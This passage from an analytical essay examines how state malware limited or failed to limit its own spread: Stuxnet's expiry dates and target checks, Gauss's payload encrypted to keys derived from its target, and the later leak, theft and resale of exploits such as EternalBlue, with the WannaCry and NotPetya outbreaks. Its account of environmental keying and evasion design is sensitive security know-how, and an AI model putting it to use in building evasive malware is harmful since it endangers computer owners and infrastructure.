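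The expiry date also depended on the infected computer's own clock, since a worm on an isolated network has few other ways to tell the date. If the clock was behind, the worm could install years after it was meant to expire, and if the clock was ahead, it would stop early. Old computers often lose the date when an internal battery dies. In *Richard Clarke on Who Was Behind the Stuxnet Attack*, a 2012 interview in Smithsonian magazine, the former White House counterterrorism chief suggested that clocks could also be wrong because people who use pirated trial software sometimes set them back by years so that the trial never runs out.

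Clarke offered this as one theory of why the worm got loose, but it does not fit the expiry date that analysts found, 24 June 2012. That date was still in the future when the interview came out, and the worm had already spread around the world by the summer of 2010, on computers whose clocks could have been correct.

The expiry date was also a setting that the operators could have extended on old copies by releasing a new version, because infected computers passed updates to each other, as with Stuxnet 0.5. According to Symantec, the April 2010 version moved the end of USB copying to a later date. Securelist infers from the dates that the attackers meant to update Stuxnet by June 2011 and to retire or replace it by June 2012, about three years after the first wave. The dates fit a planned replacement schedule much better than an emergency measure to stop the worm.

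### Ten infections and what came of them

In July 2010 Symantec began monitoring traffic to the worm's command-and-control servers. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60% of them in Iran. The computers had over 40,000 different internet addresses in more than 155 countries. The count excludes computers that could not reach the servers, including any behind an air gap. It also excludes most later infections in Iran, because the country probably blocked connections to the servers in August.

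Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the time and the computer's name and network domain to a log inside itself, so every recovered copy held the history of its own chain of infections. From 3,280 copies, the analysts reconstructed about 12,000 infections and traced them all to ten initial infections at five organisations. All five, which the dossier calls A to E, had a presence in Iran.

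| Version | Initial infections | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 4, from 23 June to 19 July 2009 | A, B, C, D |
| March 2010 | 1, on 23 March 2010 | B |
| April 2010 | 5, from 26 April to 13 May 2010 | A, B, E |

The evidence for this result covers only the 12,000 infections. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* extends the result to all of the 100,000 or more infections, for which it may also hold.

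The March 2010 version caused 69% of the traced infections. It had one initial infection, so roughly 8,300 others came from a single computer at organisation B. The new USB exploit cannot fully explain this spread, because the almost identical April version also started at organisation B and spread much less. Symantec suggests that the March copy may have started in a department with weaker security, or that the recovered copies are not representative. If the first explanation is right, the size of the outbreak depended heavily on which computer the worm infected first, which the developers could not have written into the code.

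### How people noticed the worm

On 17 June 2010 VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reported new malware that spread through a flaw in how Windows handles shortcuts. The worm had been circulating for almost a year and was two years and a week from its expiry date. In Schneier on Security's *Another Stuxnet Post* (2012), Larry Constantine, a software designer who had worked on Siemens programming tools for PLCs, says that VirusBlokAda found it on computers in Iran that it looked after for customers.

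VirusBlokAda had noticed the worm spreading, and its report described the shortcut exploit, which the developers had added in March. The exploit used a previously unknown flaw in every current version of Windows, so it was bound to interest the whole security industry, whatever the worm was for. Microsoft issued a warning in July and a patch on 2 August.

Analysts needed longer to understand the payload. Symantec reported on 6 August that Stuxnet could hide code on a PLC, but did not yet know the code's purpose. A Dutch Profibus expert then answered the company's public call for help, and his tips led the analysts to the two converter makers and the speed range that the code checked for. The target check therefore revealed what Stuxnet was built to attack, and Stuxnet had copied that check in readable form to 100,000 computers.

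### Why it got out

Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a New York Times article based on interviews with unnamed officials, describes a White House briefing about the escape in the summer of 2010. The briefers told President Obama that an error in the code had let the worm spread to an engineer's computer while the computer was connected to the centrifuges. The engineer later left Natanz and connected the computer to the internet, and the worm did not detect that its surroundings had changed. One briefer suspected that the Israelis had modified the code. Vice President Biden also blamed them, although Sanger writes that it is unclear who made the error.

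Constantine objects that a PLC cannot infect a computer, because it holds only the payload, and that Stuxnet could spread through local networks and removable media but not over the internet. The published analyses support both points, but these are mainly objections to Sanger's wording, since an engineer could still have picked up the worm from a USB stick or a project file inside the plant and carried it to another office. Constantine also claims that Stuxnet was never widespread, which is hard to reconcile with infections in more than 155 countries.

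A more serious problem is that the officials' account implies the worm was supposed to recognise Natanz and stay there, but in the versions that analysts recovered, the propagation code had no check for the plant that could have gone wrong. Only the payload tested for a particular plant. Propagation was limited by counts, dates and the marker, none of which depends on where the computer is. fast16, by contrast, compared network addresses before it copied itself. Symantec suspects that there was a fourth version, which nobody has recovered, so the officials may have been describing code that outsiders have not seen.

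The article is also wrong about the direction in which the worm spread. When it came out, Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, said it made little sense that a bug had caused Stuxnet to escape from Natanz. He thought one of Sanger's sources was trying to blame somebody else for an unforeseen side effect of the design. The infection records support him, because the operators had released the worm at several other organisations, from which it had to spread to the target on its own. By the time of the briefing, it had been spreading from some of them for a year.

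Stuxnet's design explains most of the other infections. To cross the air gap, the worm had to spread widely enough to reach somebody who would carry a USB stick to a computer that programs PLCs. Albright and colleagues concluded in 2010 that this was part of the reason Stuxnet went so far beyond its target. Symantec calls the infections elsewhere collateral damage, which the attackers may have accepted as necessary.

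Contractors who could take the worm into Natanz could also take it elsewhere. The 12,000 traced infections involved 1,800 network domains, and Symantec attributes the spread beyond the first five organisations to their collaboration with partners. Wide propagation and shared networks are enough to explain the outbreak. There may also have been a programming error, but nothing in the recovered code has to be explained by one.

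### Restraint or concealment

Clarke thought lawyers had shaped the target check. He had sat through many meetings in which government lawyers reviewed proposals for covert action, and in his experience they wanted to limit the effects to prevent collateral damage. This was one of his reasons for thinking the United States had made Stuxnet. He was inferring from the style of the code, and did not claim in his interview with Smithsonian magazine to have seen the legal review.

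The inference is reasonable for the payload. Lawyers who apply the law of armed conflict worry mainly about injury and physical damage to civilians, and the four checks address those harms. They might not have worried much about an infected office computer on which nothing happened. On this reading, strict checks on the payload are compatible with loose limits on propagation.

But the attackers had other reasons to want a target check. The attack code sent commands in the formats of two particular makers' converters and would not have worked properly on anything else. A wrecked paper mill would also have brought in investigators who might have found the worm. Sanger's sources say the attackers wanted the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. The long wait and the replayed frequencies served this purpose.

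The limits on copying are harder to explain as legal restraint. Deleting the worm from a USB stick after three infections reduces the spread but also removes the evidence. A lawyer worried about civilian computers would probably not have accepted a three-year life, an exploit usable until 2030, or an expiry date that left existing infections in place.

A commentary published by Good Morning America accepts that the controls were there to limit collateral damage, but suggests that they failed because the designers took them less seriously than the attack. It says the worm was due to shut itself down on a date in 2009, which fits the stop dates in Stuxnet 0.5 but none of the published dates in the versions that spread.

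The White House briefing also counts a little against Clarke. According to Sanger, Obama feared that the code could do damage outside the plant, and he got hedged answers. If lawyers had approved the target check as a guarantee against such damage, the briefers would probably have said so with some confidence.

The attackers may also have stopped caring very much about secrecy. In *To kill a centrifuge*, a study of both attacks, Langner points out that the later version was much simpler and much less stealthy than the earlier one. It contained the old valve attack, disabled but still readable, which later helped analysts identify the target. He speculates that the attackers had realised they were running the first field experiment with a new kind of weapon, and that detection no longer worried them so much. Hagerott (2014), in an editorial on Langner's paper, takes from it the idea that the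 attackers wanted to signal their abilities to Iran and the world.

The replayed frequencies, which gave the control room a false picture, do not fit very well with the idea that the attackers wanted to be noticed. However, the attackers may have thought separately about being discovered by the operators at Natanz and by antivirus companies. They took great care to deceive the operators and much less care to hide from the companies.

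On the published evidence, the target check probably served both restraint and concealment, and one cannot separate the two purposes by reading the code. The limits on propagation look more like concealment and routine version management. *Yet another reason to keep the lawyers out of cyberops*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, complains that lawyers' restrictions leave such operations "anything but covert". The complaint has some force here, because Symantec could learn what to look for from a check strict enough to satisfy a lawyer.

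### The centrifuges at Natanz

The usual estimate of the damage is about 1,000 centrifuges, and it comes from two sources that disagree about when they broke.

Albright and colleagues used quarterly reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visited the plant. In November 2009, Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed. By late January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one module, A26. Those cascades held 1,804 centrifuges, and Albright and colleagues think Iran replaced about 1,000 of them. The plant's IR-1 centrifuges were unreliable, and officials close to the agency put normal breakage at up to 10% a year. That would be up to about 870 a year across the plant, or a little over 200 in three months, so replacing 1,000 in such a short time was far above normal.

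According to Sanger's article, a new version of the worm disabled nearly 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010, a few weeks after the escape. The inspectors' figures are better evidence for the date, since the agency published them at the time and the officials were recalling events up to two years later. The officials may have been describing the same losses as the inspectors. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, also pointed to the earlier date when he said in November 2010 that Westerners had sent the virus "one year and several months ago".

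If the earlier date is right, the centrifuges broke before the March 2010 version existed. The June 2009 version, which has few traced infections, would have done the known damage, and the March 2010 version would have caused most of the outbreak afterwards. The wider spread therefore seems not to have been worth it for the attackers. But analysts recovered very few copies from 2009, so they may underestimate how far the first version spread.

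It is not certain that Stuxnet broke the centrifuges. A rotor spinning at 1,410 Hz has a wall speed of 443 metres per second, very close to the maximum of 440 to 450 that its aluminium can stand. Albright and colleagues doubt that the motors could reach full speed in 15 minutes, though the rotors might have come close enough to break. The researchers also could not confirm that Natanz used converters from either of the two makers. A bad batch of parts could have caused similar losses, although it would not explain why the machines had run for months first. Langner notes that nobody has published how many PLCs Stuxnet infected.

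The target check may also have protected part of the intended target. Module A24, next to the damaged one, ran relatively well. Iran bought converters from several countries and changed suppliers several times, so Albright and colleagues suggest that A24 may have had too few of the right kind to set off the attack. A strict check can make a weapon spare equipment it was meant to damage, and the attackers would not necessarily have found out.

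Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme vary just as much. Sanger reports internal government estimates of 18 months to two years, but also reports that experts doubted them, noting that enrichment had steadily recovered. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, while the centrifuges in A26 were being replaced, but stayed well below what the machines should have produced. President Ahmadinejad admitted only to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges".

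### Damage elsewhere

Around 40,000 of the computers that Symantec counted were outside Iran. Clarke says the worm did no damage on any of them, and none of the published studies describes broken machinery at any plant other than Natanz. The target check is the main reason the worm could spread this far without known damage elsewhere.

The remains of the valve attack were less well guarded. Symantec found that when an engineer loaded a program onto a 417, the new versions went through part of the old procedure without first checking for the values that identified the right plant. The old attack could not run because a piece of code was missing. But if the PLC contained a data block with a certain number, Stuxnet would change three bytes in it and might disrupt whatever the PLC was controlling. Nobody has reported that this happened. The four checks could not have prevented such an accident,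 because they belonged to a different part of the payload.

The owners of the infected computers still had to find and remove the worm, and Siemens, Microsoft and two companies whose stolen digital certificates the attackers had used also had to respond. The worm's spread also exposed its code, and Clarke worried that thousands of people now had a copy they could take apart and alter. The 2012 expiry date did not affect copies they had already saved.

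## 2012: Gauss and payloads encrypted to their target

Analysts learned what Stuxnet was built to attack by reading its target check. A plain target check is a comparison stored in the same file as the payload it controls, so anyone who captures the file can read the condition and then remove it or copy the payload without it.

Encrypting a payload protects it only if the key is not in the same file. The developers of Gauss, a spying tool that became public in August 2012, used two kinds of encryption. They encrypted its USB files with a simple routine that needs no outside information, and *Gauss*, Kaspersky's main report on the tool, prints the few lines of code that undo it. Some of those files also contained a second payload, which Kaspersky could not read because the key had to come from the target computer.

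### A key made from the surroundings

The method dates from 1998, when the cryptographers Riordan and Schneier published *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents*. The paper considers programs that must travel through other people's computers without revealing their purpose. It assumes the worst case, in which an adversary holds the program and controls everything the program can observe. Smart card makers can build tamper-resistant hardware, but software is "completely and trivially observable", so the program must not contain the secret at all.

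Their solution uses a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length and which nobody can feasibly run backwards. Let H be the hash function and N some fact about the target, such as the name of a computer on its internal network. In one version of the scheme, the developer does the following:

1. Compute K = H(N) and encrypt the payload with K.
2. Compute M = H(K), which is N hashed twice, and store M in the program.
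3. Leave N and K out of the program.

On every machine it reaches, the program hashes each value it finds twice and compares the result with M, the hash it carries. If a result matches, hashing the original value once gives the key, K. An analyst without the matching value has only M, and would have to reverse the hash function, H, to get K.

In one harmless example from the paper, an inventor wants to search a patent database for a smoke detector with a snooze button without revealing the idea to the database's owner. Another example is a "directed virus" that can decrypt its instructions only inside one company's network. Someone who examined the virus without knowing which company it targeted could not find out what the instructions were.

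Riordan and Schneier concede that an adversary who has both the program and the target environment can read everything. An adversary can also guess, by hashing likely values of N until one of them gives M. They suggest making this harder by computing the key from several facts at once. If a network has 100 computers and the key comes from the names of three, the program has to try at most a million combinations there. An outsider with a list of 100 million computer names would face 10^24. (These numbers are illustrative.)

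The paper also describes an expiry date that, unlike Stuxnet's, does not rely on the infected computer's clock. A server holds a secret and computes the payload's key from that secret, a random number and the expiry date. It gives out the key only before that date, so a program that requests it later cannot decrypt its payload. The program must connect to the server, so the method does not work behind an air gap. An analyst who captures the program before the expiry date could presumably request the key too, and the paper acknowledges that the server's owner might help an analyst.

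### What fed the key in Gauss

Kaspersky found Gauss in June 2012 while looking for malware related to Flame, another spying tool. Gauss stole browser passwords and other data, including login details for several Lebanese banks. By 31 July the company had counted about 2,500 infected computers among its customers, 1,660 of them in Lebanon, 483 in Israel and 261 in the Palestinian territories. It thought the true total could be in the tens of thousands.

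One module of Gauss put spying files on USB sticks. When somebody plugged such a stick into another vulnerable Windows computer, the files collected information and saved it in a hidden file on the stick. Several versions of these files also had three small encrypted sections and a larger encrypted block, which is probably the payload itself. Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, also from August 2012, explains how the code looked for the key:

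- It listed the entries in Path, a Windows setting that tells the computer which folders to search for programs.
- It listed the names in the Program Files folder, where most Windows software goes, but kept only those whose first character comes after "z" in the standard character table. This leaves out names that begin with an ordinary English letter or a digit. Names that begin with an Arabic or Hebrew letter, or with a symbol such as "~", remain.
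- It joined these strings in pairs, added some fixed random bytes called a salt, and hashed the result. It then hashed the hash 10,000 times and compared the outcome with a stored value.
- If a pair matched, the code repeated the hashing with a different salt and derived a 128-bit key from the result. If no pair matched, it stopped.

The second salt does the same job as the second hash in the 1998 scheme. The stored value lets the code confirm that it has found the right pair without revealing the key.

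This check is extremely unlikely to pass by accident, because a wrong pair of names has about one chance in 3 × 10^38 of matching a 128-bit value. The patterns in fast16, by comparison, matched files from two unrelated programs. However, two computers with the same program in the same folders would both pass the Gauss check. If the folder belonged to a widely sold banking program, all its users could pass, so whether the check singles out one target depends on how rare the software is.

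### Guessing the names

Trying all 2^128 possible keys is hopeless, because at 10^11 keys a second the search would take around 10^20 years. It makes much more sense to guess the names.

Suppose an analyst has a million candidate Path strings and a million candidate folder names, and has to hash each pair about 10,000 times:

10^6 × 10^6 = 10^12 pairs

10^12 × 10^4 = 10^16 hashes

10^16 / 10^11 hashes a second = 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours

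The assumed speed of 10^11 hashes a second was already achievable in 2012. That December Jens Steube, who wrote the password-recovery program hashcat, released a free tool for attacking Gauss. According to Kaspersky's *Hashcat's GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012), the tool tested 489,000 candidates a second on one graphics card, or about 4.9 billion hashes a second. About 20 cards would reach the assumed speed, and a single card would need about 24 days for the search in the example.

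The 10,000 rounds slow the analyst down a lot. With one hash per pair, the same search would take ten seconds. The rounds barely slow the attackers' code. A real computer has few Path entries and very few oddly named program folders, so the code can test all the pairs in well under a second.

An analyst whose lists contained the right names could decrypt the payload within 28 hours, so it stays secret only if at least one of the right strings is missing from those lists. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations of names it knew, without success. A longer list or a faster machine would not help if the folder belongs to software that exists only at the target.

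Readers of Schneier on Security argued in August 2012 about how likely this was. Clive Robinson thought the problem might be easier than it looked, because people choose readable program names and so the number of plausible names is small. He guessed that the qualifying computers numbered in the low thousands. Others replied that the program could be private to one institution. They also pointed out that Windows gives some special folders long random identifiers in curly brackets, which no list of guesses could cover, and that a curly bracket comes after "z".

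Another reader suggested that the folder might not belong to a real program, and that other malware could have left it there to supply part of the key. The name would then be a secret chosen by the operators, much like the keys that the operators of some later tools held. These commenters were outsiders, but no one has published a solution since, which makes Robinson's optimism look less plausible.

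Analysts may also have more than one payload to decrypt. Kaspersky published data from four versions of the files, each with its own salts, so an analyst would have to repeat the whole search for each version. In Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012), the Hungarian researcher Boldizsár Bencsáth warned that victims might have received different payloads.

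### Whether anyone has opened it

Kaspersky published the first 32 bytes of the longer encrypted sections and asked cryptographers and mathematicians for help. *JSAR-12-222-01*, a US government advisory issued the same year by ICS-CERT and US-CERT, listed the payload's function as unknown. No public report of a decryption has turned up since. The appeal was still online in September 2026 with no note of a solution.

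Someone might have decrypted the payload and kept quiet. In *What ever happened with Gauss?*, a thread on hashcat's forum, abc882 (2020) asked whether this had happened, and the thread contains no reply. The owner of a target computer would not need to guess the right names, since they would already be on the disk. The encryption therefore hides the payload better from antivirus companies and other bystanders than from the victim, who may well be the attackers' main opponent.

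Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky told Dark Reading that decrypting the payload might not identify the target. Someone who guessed the two names would also have a strong clue about where the payload was meant to run, but someone who found the key directly would not, because the names can't be worked out from the key. He thought very few people would ever have access to the decrypted code, even if Kaspersky broke the encryption, whereas anyone could cut and paste Stuxnet's attack code for PLCs.

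The evidence so far suggests that the encryption has protected the payload from reuse far better than a plain target check could have. It did not protect the rest of Gauss, so the password-stealing modules and the exploit on the USB sticks were readable. The exploit used the same Windows shortcut flaw as Stuxnet, and Kaspersky considered it more effective than Stuxnet's. Microsoft had patched the flaw in 2010, so the exploit had limited value for anyone who copied it.

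### What the attackers give up

The attackers must know the relevant names on the target computer, correct to the last character, before they can build the payload. Gauss may have helped to collect this information. Its main spying module recorded the names of the folders in Program Files, and its files on USB sticks recorded Windows environment variables, the type of setting that includes Path. Nobody has shown that the operators used this information to make keys, but it was the information they would have needed, and the sticks could carry it back from computers with no internet connection.

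The operators' knowledge of the target also has to stay correct. One reader of Schneier on Security observed that renaming a single folder defeats the tool. An administrator might also defeat it by reinstalling the program on another drive, without knowing that Gauss existed. The payload would then never run, and if the computer was behind an air gap, the operators might not find out why.

A hash also cannot be used to test whether a value is within a range or above a minimum. Stuxnet accepted a range of motor speeds and any number of the right frequency converters above a minimum. If its developers had computed a key from the exact number of converters, one extra converter would have produced a completely different key.

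Developers could use coarse categories instead, but then an analyst could try every combination. For the fuel depot in the earlier example, 1,000 PLC models and up to 1,000 pumps give only a million combinations, which would take a tenth of a second to test at the speed assumed above. The facts that best describe what a plant does tend to be easy to guess, while a strange folder name makes a good key but reveals almost nothing about the machinery. This seems to me the most serious limit on environmental keying as a form of restraint.

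To tolerate small changes at the target, Riordan and Schneier proposed splitting the key into shares so that, for example, any seven of ten features are enough to rebuild it. But in the scheme they describe, the program stores a separate check value for each feature, which makes it much easier to decrypt because an analyst can confirm the features one at a time. Gauss hashed its two names together, so a million candidates for each made a trillion pairs. With separate check values, there would be only two million guesses, and the search would take a fifth of a second instead of 28 hours.

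Nobody outside the operation can verify what the payload does. Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode told Dark Reading that the encryption showed the developers were trying to keep something dangerous from spreading out of control. Kaspersky noted that the encrypted block was big enough to hold sabotage code like Stuxnet's. Both were guessing, and the block's size only shows how much code it could hold. The owner of an infected computer in Lebanon could confirm that the payload did not decrypt there, which is reassuring, but could not tell whether it would steal a password or wreck a power station somewhere else.

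### Keys made after arrival

Other attackers have since found an easier way to use environmental keying. MITRE ATT&CK's *Execution Guardrails*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists about ten groups and tools that use such keying in some form. The spying tool InvisiMole, for instance, can encrypt its components on the victim's computer with a Windows feature that ties them to that machine. The attackers don't need to know the machine's details in advance, because the tool is already on the machine when it makes the key.

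A key made on arrival helps conceal the components if somebody later copies them to a laboratory, but it does not restrict where the tool can go, because the key works on whatever computer the tool has reached, including the wrong one.

Some of these keys are also weak. According to the catalogue, PowerPunch, another tool, makes its key from the serial number of a disk volume. On Windows, this number usually has 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible values. Steube's graphics card could have hashed all of them once in under a second.

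MITRE ATT&CK classifies environmental keying as a way to evade defences, but advises defenders not to block it, partly because it may protect computers the attackers did not mean to hit.

### Self-removal in Duqu and Flame

Duqu and Flame, two spying tools from the same period, had limits on how long they stayed on a computer. Duqu removed itself after a set time, and Flame deleted itself when its operators sent a command. Unlike Stuxnet's expiry date, both mechanisms removed existing infections.

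A removal command lets the operators react to events, such as the discovery of the tool, but unlike a timer, it does not work behind an air gap.

Gauss also had a small self-removal mechanism. Each infected USB stick carried a counter, set to 30 in the copies Kaspersky examined, that dropped by one each time the spying files ran from the stick. At zero, the files deleted themselves but left the stolen data behind. The mechanism was plainly meant to serve the spying, since the operators still wanted the data.

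Like Stuxnet's expiry date, these mechanisms leave saved copies intact and readable, and analysts can use such copies to find related programs. Kaspersky's analysts studied Flame's structure and the way it stored text, searched for other programs built like it, and found Gauss within weeks of detecting Flame.

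## 2016–2026: stolen, captured and copied tools

Most copies of Stuxnet, Flame and Gauss that analysts studied came from infected computers. Outsiders have also stolen tools from the agencies or contractors that held them, captured them while their operators were using them, and rebuilt parts of them from published analysis. In the most damaging case, other states used EternalBlue, an exploit stolen from the NSA, in two worldwide attacks in 2017. People who reuse a tool mostly want its exploits, but the target checks are usually in the payload.

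### The Shadow Brokers and Peter Williams

In August 2016, the Shadow Brokers began leaking tools that they said came from the Equation Group, the security industry's name for hackers it links to the NSA. According to Symantec's 2019 report *Buckeye*, they first released samples and offered the full collection to the highest bidder, then published more in stages. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, dates the main release to 14 April 2017.

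That release included EternalBlue and two related Windows exploits, EternalRomance and EternalSynergy. It also included DoublePulsar, a backdoor that gives an operator continued access to a computer, and FuzzBunch, a program for managing the whole set. Other leaked files contained the driver list that mentions fast16 and a secret key for activating another of the group's tools. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got any of this.

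Much more is known about a later theft by Peter Williams, an executive at a contractor that sold exploits only to the US government and its allies. Williams, an Australian, had earlier worked for his country's equivalent of the NSA. The Department of Justice does not name the contractor, but Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025) identifies it as Trenchant, part of the defence company L3Harris. In October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets. He admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker.

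Trenchant kept its code behind an air gap. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes how Williams, who had legitimate access, copied the code to a portable drive in Washington and Sydney. He moved it to his own computer, removed anything that pointed to him or the company, and sent it to the buyer under the name John Taylor. He made his first sale in 2022, for about $240,000. The company learned only in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code, and it had Williams oversee the internal inquiry, which found no breach of the secure network. He signed his last contract in June 2025, knowing that the FBI was investigating.

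A coded lock on the exploits would probably not have stopped Williams. A permissive action link (PAL) restrains the soldiers who guard a warhead because somebody else holds the code, but a company that develops exploits has to let its staff read and test them. Williams may even have written some of what he sold, and a developer can keep a version from before the lock was added. According to court documents, Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using "code he wrote and sold" to the Russians.

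On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, as the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* announced. The same day, the US Treasury sanctioned the buyer, a St Petersburg firm called Operation Zero. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* quotes the Treasury's finding that the firm had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user".

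Prosecutors put the loss at $35 million, which Zero Day traces to Williams's own estimate for two of the tools. In May 2026 the court ordered him to pay Trenchant and its parent company $10 million, bringing his total restitution to $11.3 million, according to Zero Day. His lawyer argued that the exploits were commercial products rather than classified government tools, and that Williams had chosen the ones he thought least likely to cause harm.

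### Second-hand exploits

What happens after a resale is usually invisible, but Google's analysts managed to follow one set of exploits through three owners. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits for iPhones, which they saw in use throughout 2025:

- In February, a customer of a commercial surveillance company used parts of it in narrowly targeted operations.
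- In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on hacked Ukrainian websites. Only selected iPhone users in one geographic area received it.
- By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake financial websites. These delivered it to iPhone users wherever they were, with a payload that looked for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details.

Google does not name the kit's maker and says it is unclear how the kit passed from one group to the next. The company thinks the pattern suggests an active second-hand market.

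The geographic limit in the Ukrainian operation was only a choice about who should receive the kit, so the criminals could send it to other people without bypassing any restriction. Some of the kit's components were encrypted for delivery, but in at least one case the criminals mistakenly put a debugging version online, with every exploit readable. A developer who relies on encryption to keep a tool secret therefore also depends on every later user to handle it competently.

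Coruna may not be unusual. The Google Threat Intelligence Group has since described DarkSword, another set of iPhone exploits. Several separate groups had adopted it, including the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna.

### Buckeye: capture during use

Other outsiders had Equation Group tools before the Shadow Brokers did. On 31 March 2016, more than four months before the Shadow Brokers' first release, a group that Symantec calls Buckeye used a version of DoublePulsar against a target in Hong Kong. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Symantec does not name countries in such reports, but Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) and others link Buckeye to China.

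Buckeye delivered the backdoor with its own exploit program, which combined two Windows flaws. It took one from the NSA's method, since EternalRomance and EternalSynergy used the same flaw, and added the other itself. The second flaw was a zero-day that leaked information about a computer's memory, and Microsoft did not patch it until March 2019.

Symantec says Buckeye may have rebuilt the tools from traces in recorded network traffic, perhaps after watching an Equation Group attack. The technical evidence gives this some support. Buckeye's variant of DoublePulsar could attack newer versions of Windows than the variant that later leaked, so it probably came from a different source. Buckeye also never used FuzzBunch, which someone who broke into the arsenal would probably have taken too. Symantec thinks the evidence gives less support to theft from a poorly secured Equation Group server or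 a leak by an insider, but it does not rule out either.

If the traffic theory is right, the NSA lost these tools by using them. An exploit has to reach the target's computer in a form that works there, and a target who records everything that arrives will have a copy. Limits on propagation can reduce the number of places where the exploit might be copied, but even an operation with a single victim exposes it to that victim.

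Eric Chien of Symantec told CBS News that this was the first such case the company had seen, and that he was surprised that nobody had noticed for two years. But a defender who caught Buckeye using the backdoor before the leak would have had little reason to connect it with the NSA, so there may be other cases.

Buckeye seemed to disappear in mid-2017, but someone kept using its exploit program and its version of DoublePulsar until at least September 2018. Symantec does not know whether this was Buckeye or another group that had received the tools.

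### Stuxnet's parts

By late July 2010, within weeks of Stuxnet's discovery, the security company ESET had found ordinary criminal malware that exploited the same Windows shortcut flaw. Microsoft patched the flaw that August, but the patch was incomplete and Microsoft had to issue another in 2015. Even so, Kaspersky reported in 2017 that almost a quarter of its customers who had encountered any exploit during the previous year had encountered one for this flaw.

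It's often impossible to tell whether a criminal worked from a published report or from a copy of the worm, since both were easy to get. Stuxnet's target check couldn't prevent either kind of reuse, because the exploit ran long before any code looked for a Siemens PLC. The exploit could start a program that stole passwords as easily as one that attacked centrifuges.

The rest of Stuxnet has been much less useful to criminals. In September 2026 somebody posted a purported reconstruction of its source code on the code-sharing site GitHub. Amir (2026) reports in the TechRadar article *How the mighty have fallen* that it was apparently built from decompiled copies, which software had translated back into code programmers can read, and that AI may have helped. Nobody has verified that the code is faithful to the original or tested whether it works, and partial decompilations were already public.

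Even a perfect reconstruction would not be a ready-made weapon, because Microsoft patched the exploits long ago and the payload suits only one kind of plant. Deleting the target check would not adapt the payload to damage a different plant. That would require intelligence as detailed as what the original attackers had about Natanz. A reader could still learn from the reconstruction how to hide code on a PLC, a technique that is easier to reuse elsewhere than the attack on the centrifuges.

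### EternalBlue from the NSA to the patch

EternalBlue was far easier to reuse because it worked on ordinary Windows computers. It exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network, and gave the attacker control of a computer without a password or any action by its user. The attacker could then run any payload on it.

According to a Washington Post article of May 2017, the NSA used the exploit for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft. The public part of the story took only three and a half months:

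| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft patches the flaw in supported versions of Windows | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

The warning gave defenders a month to prepare before the leak and almost two months before the first big outbreak. Many organisations did not use that time. Some were slow to install the patch, and others still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft released a public patch only after WannaCry struck.

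### WannaCry and its stop domain

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Its developers combined it with EternalBlue and DoublePulsar to make a worm that tried addresses on the local network and at random across the internet. Unlike fast16, it had no rule confining it to private address ranges. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries within two days. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea.

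Britain's National Health Service was among the worst affected. The National Audit Office found the attack disrupted about a third of the 236 NHS trusts in England, and estimated that they cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The health department later put the cost at £92 million. Cyence, a risk-modelling company, estimated worldwide losses of up to $4 billion.

The worm contained a stop condition. Before encrypting or spreading, each copy tried to reach a web address made of a long string of meaningless letters, and exited if it got an answer. Nobody had registered the address, so at first no answer came. On the afternoon of 12 May the British researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed the address in the code and registered it for about ten dollars to monitor the infections, without knowing that this would stop them.

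Hutchins thought the check was probably a clumsy way to avoid analysis. Malware laboratories often run programs on an isolated computer that answers every web request, so an answer from a non-existent address would mean that the program was in a laboratory. Once the address existed, every copy that could reach it behaved as though it were in a laboratory. The developers are much less likely to have meant the check as an emergency off switch, since anybody who read the code could have triggered it.

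As a constraint, the stop domain had an advantage over Stuxnet's expiry date, because it could halt copies within hours of a decision that no developer had planned. It also had serious gaps:

- Files that WannaCry had already encrypted stayed encrypted.
- A copy on a network that could not reach the internet directly got no answer and went on spreading.
- Anyone could alter the check. Versions with a different address appeared within days, as did one with no working check, although its ransomware component was broken.

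In August 2018, more than a year after Hutchins registered the address, a variant of WannaCry halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

### NotPetya's route out of Ukraine

The attackers behind NotPetya started with a much narrower group of targets, the users of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian program for accounts and tax returns. They broke into the company that made it and sent the malware to its customers as a software update on 27 June 2017. The malware displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not recover the data, so its real purpose was destruction. The United States and Britain attributed it to the Russian military.

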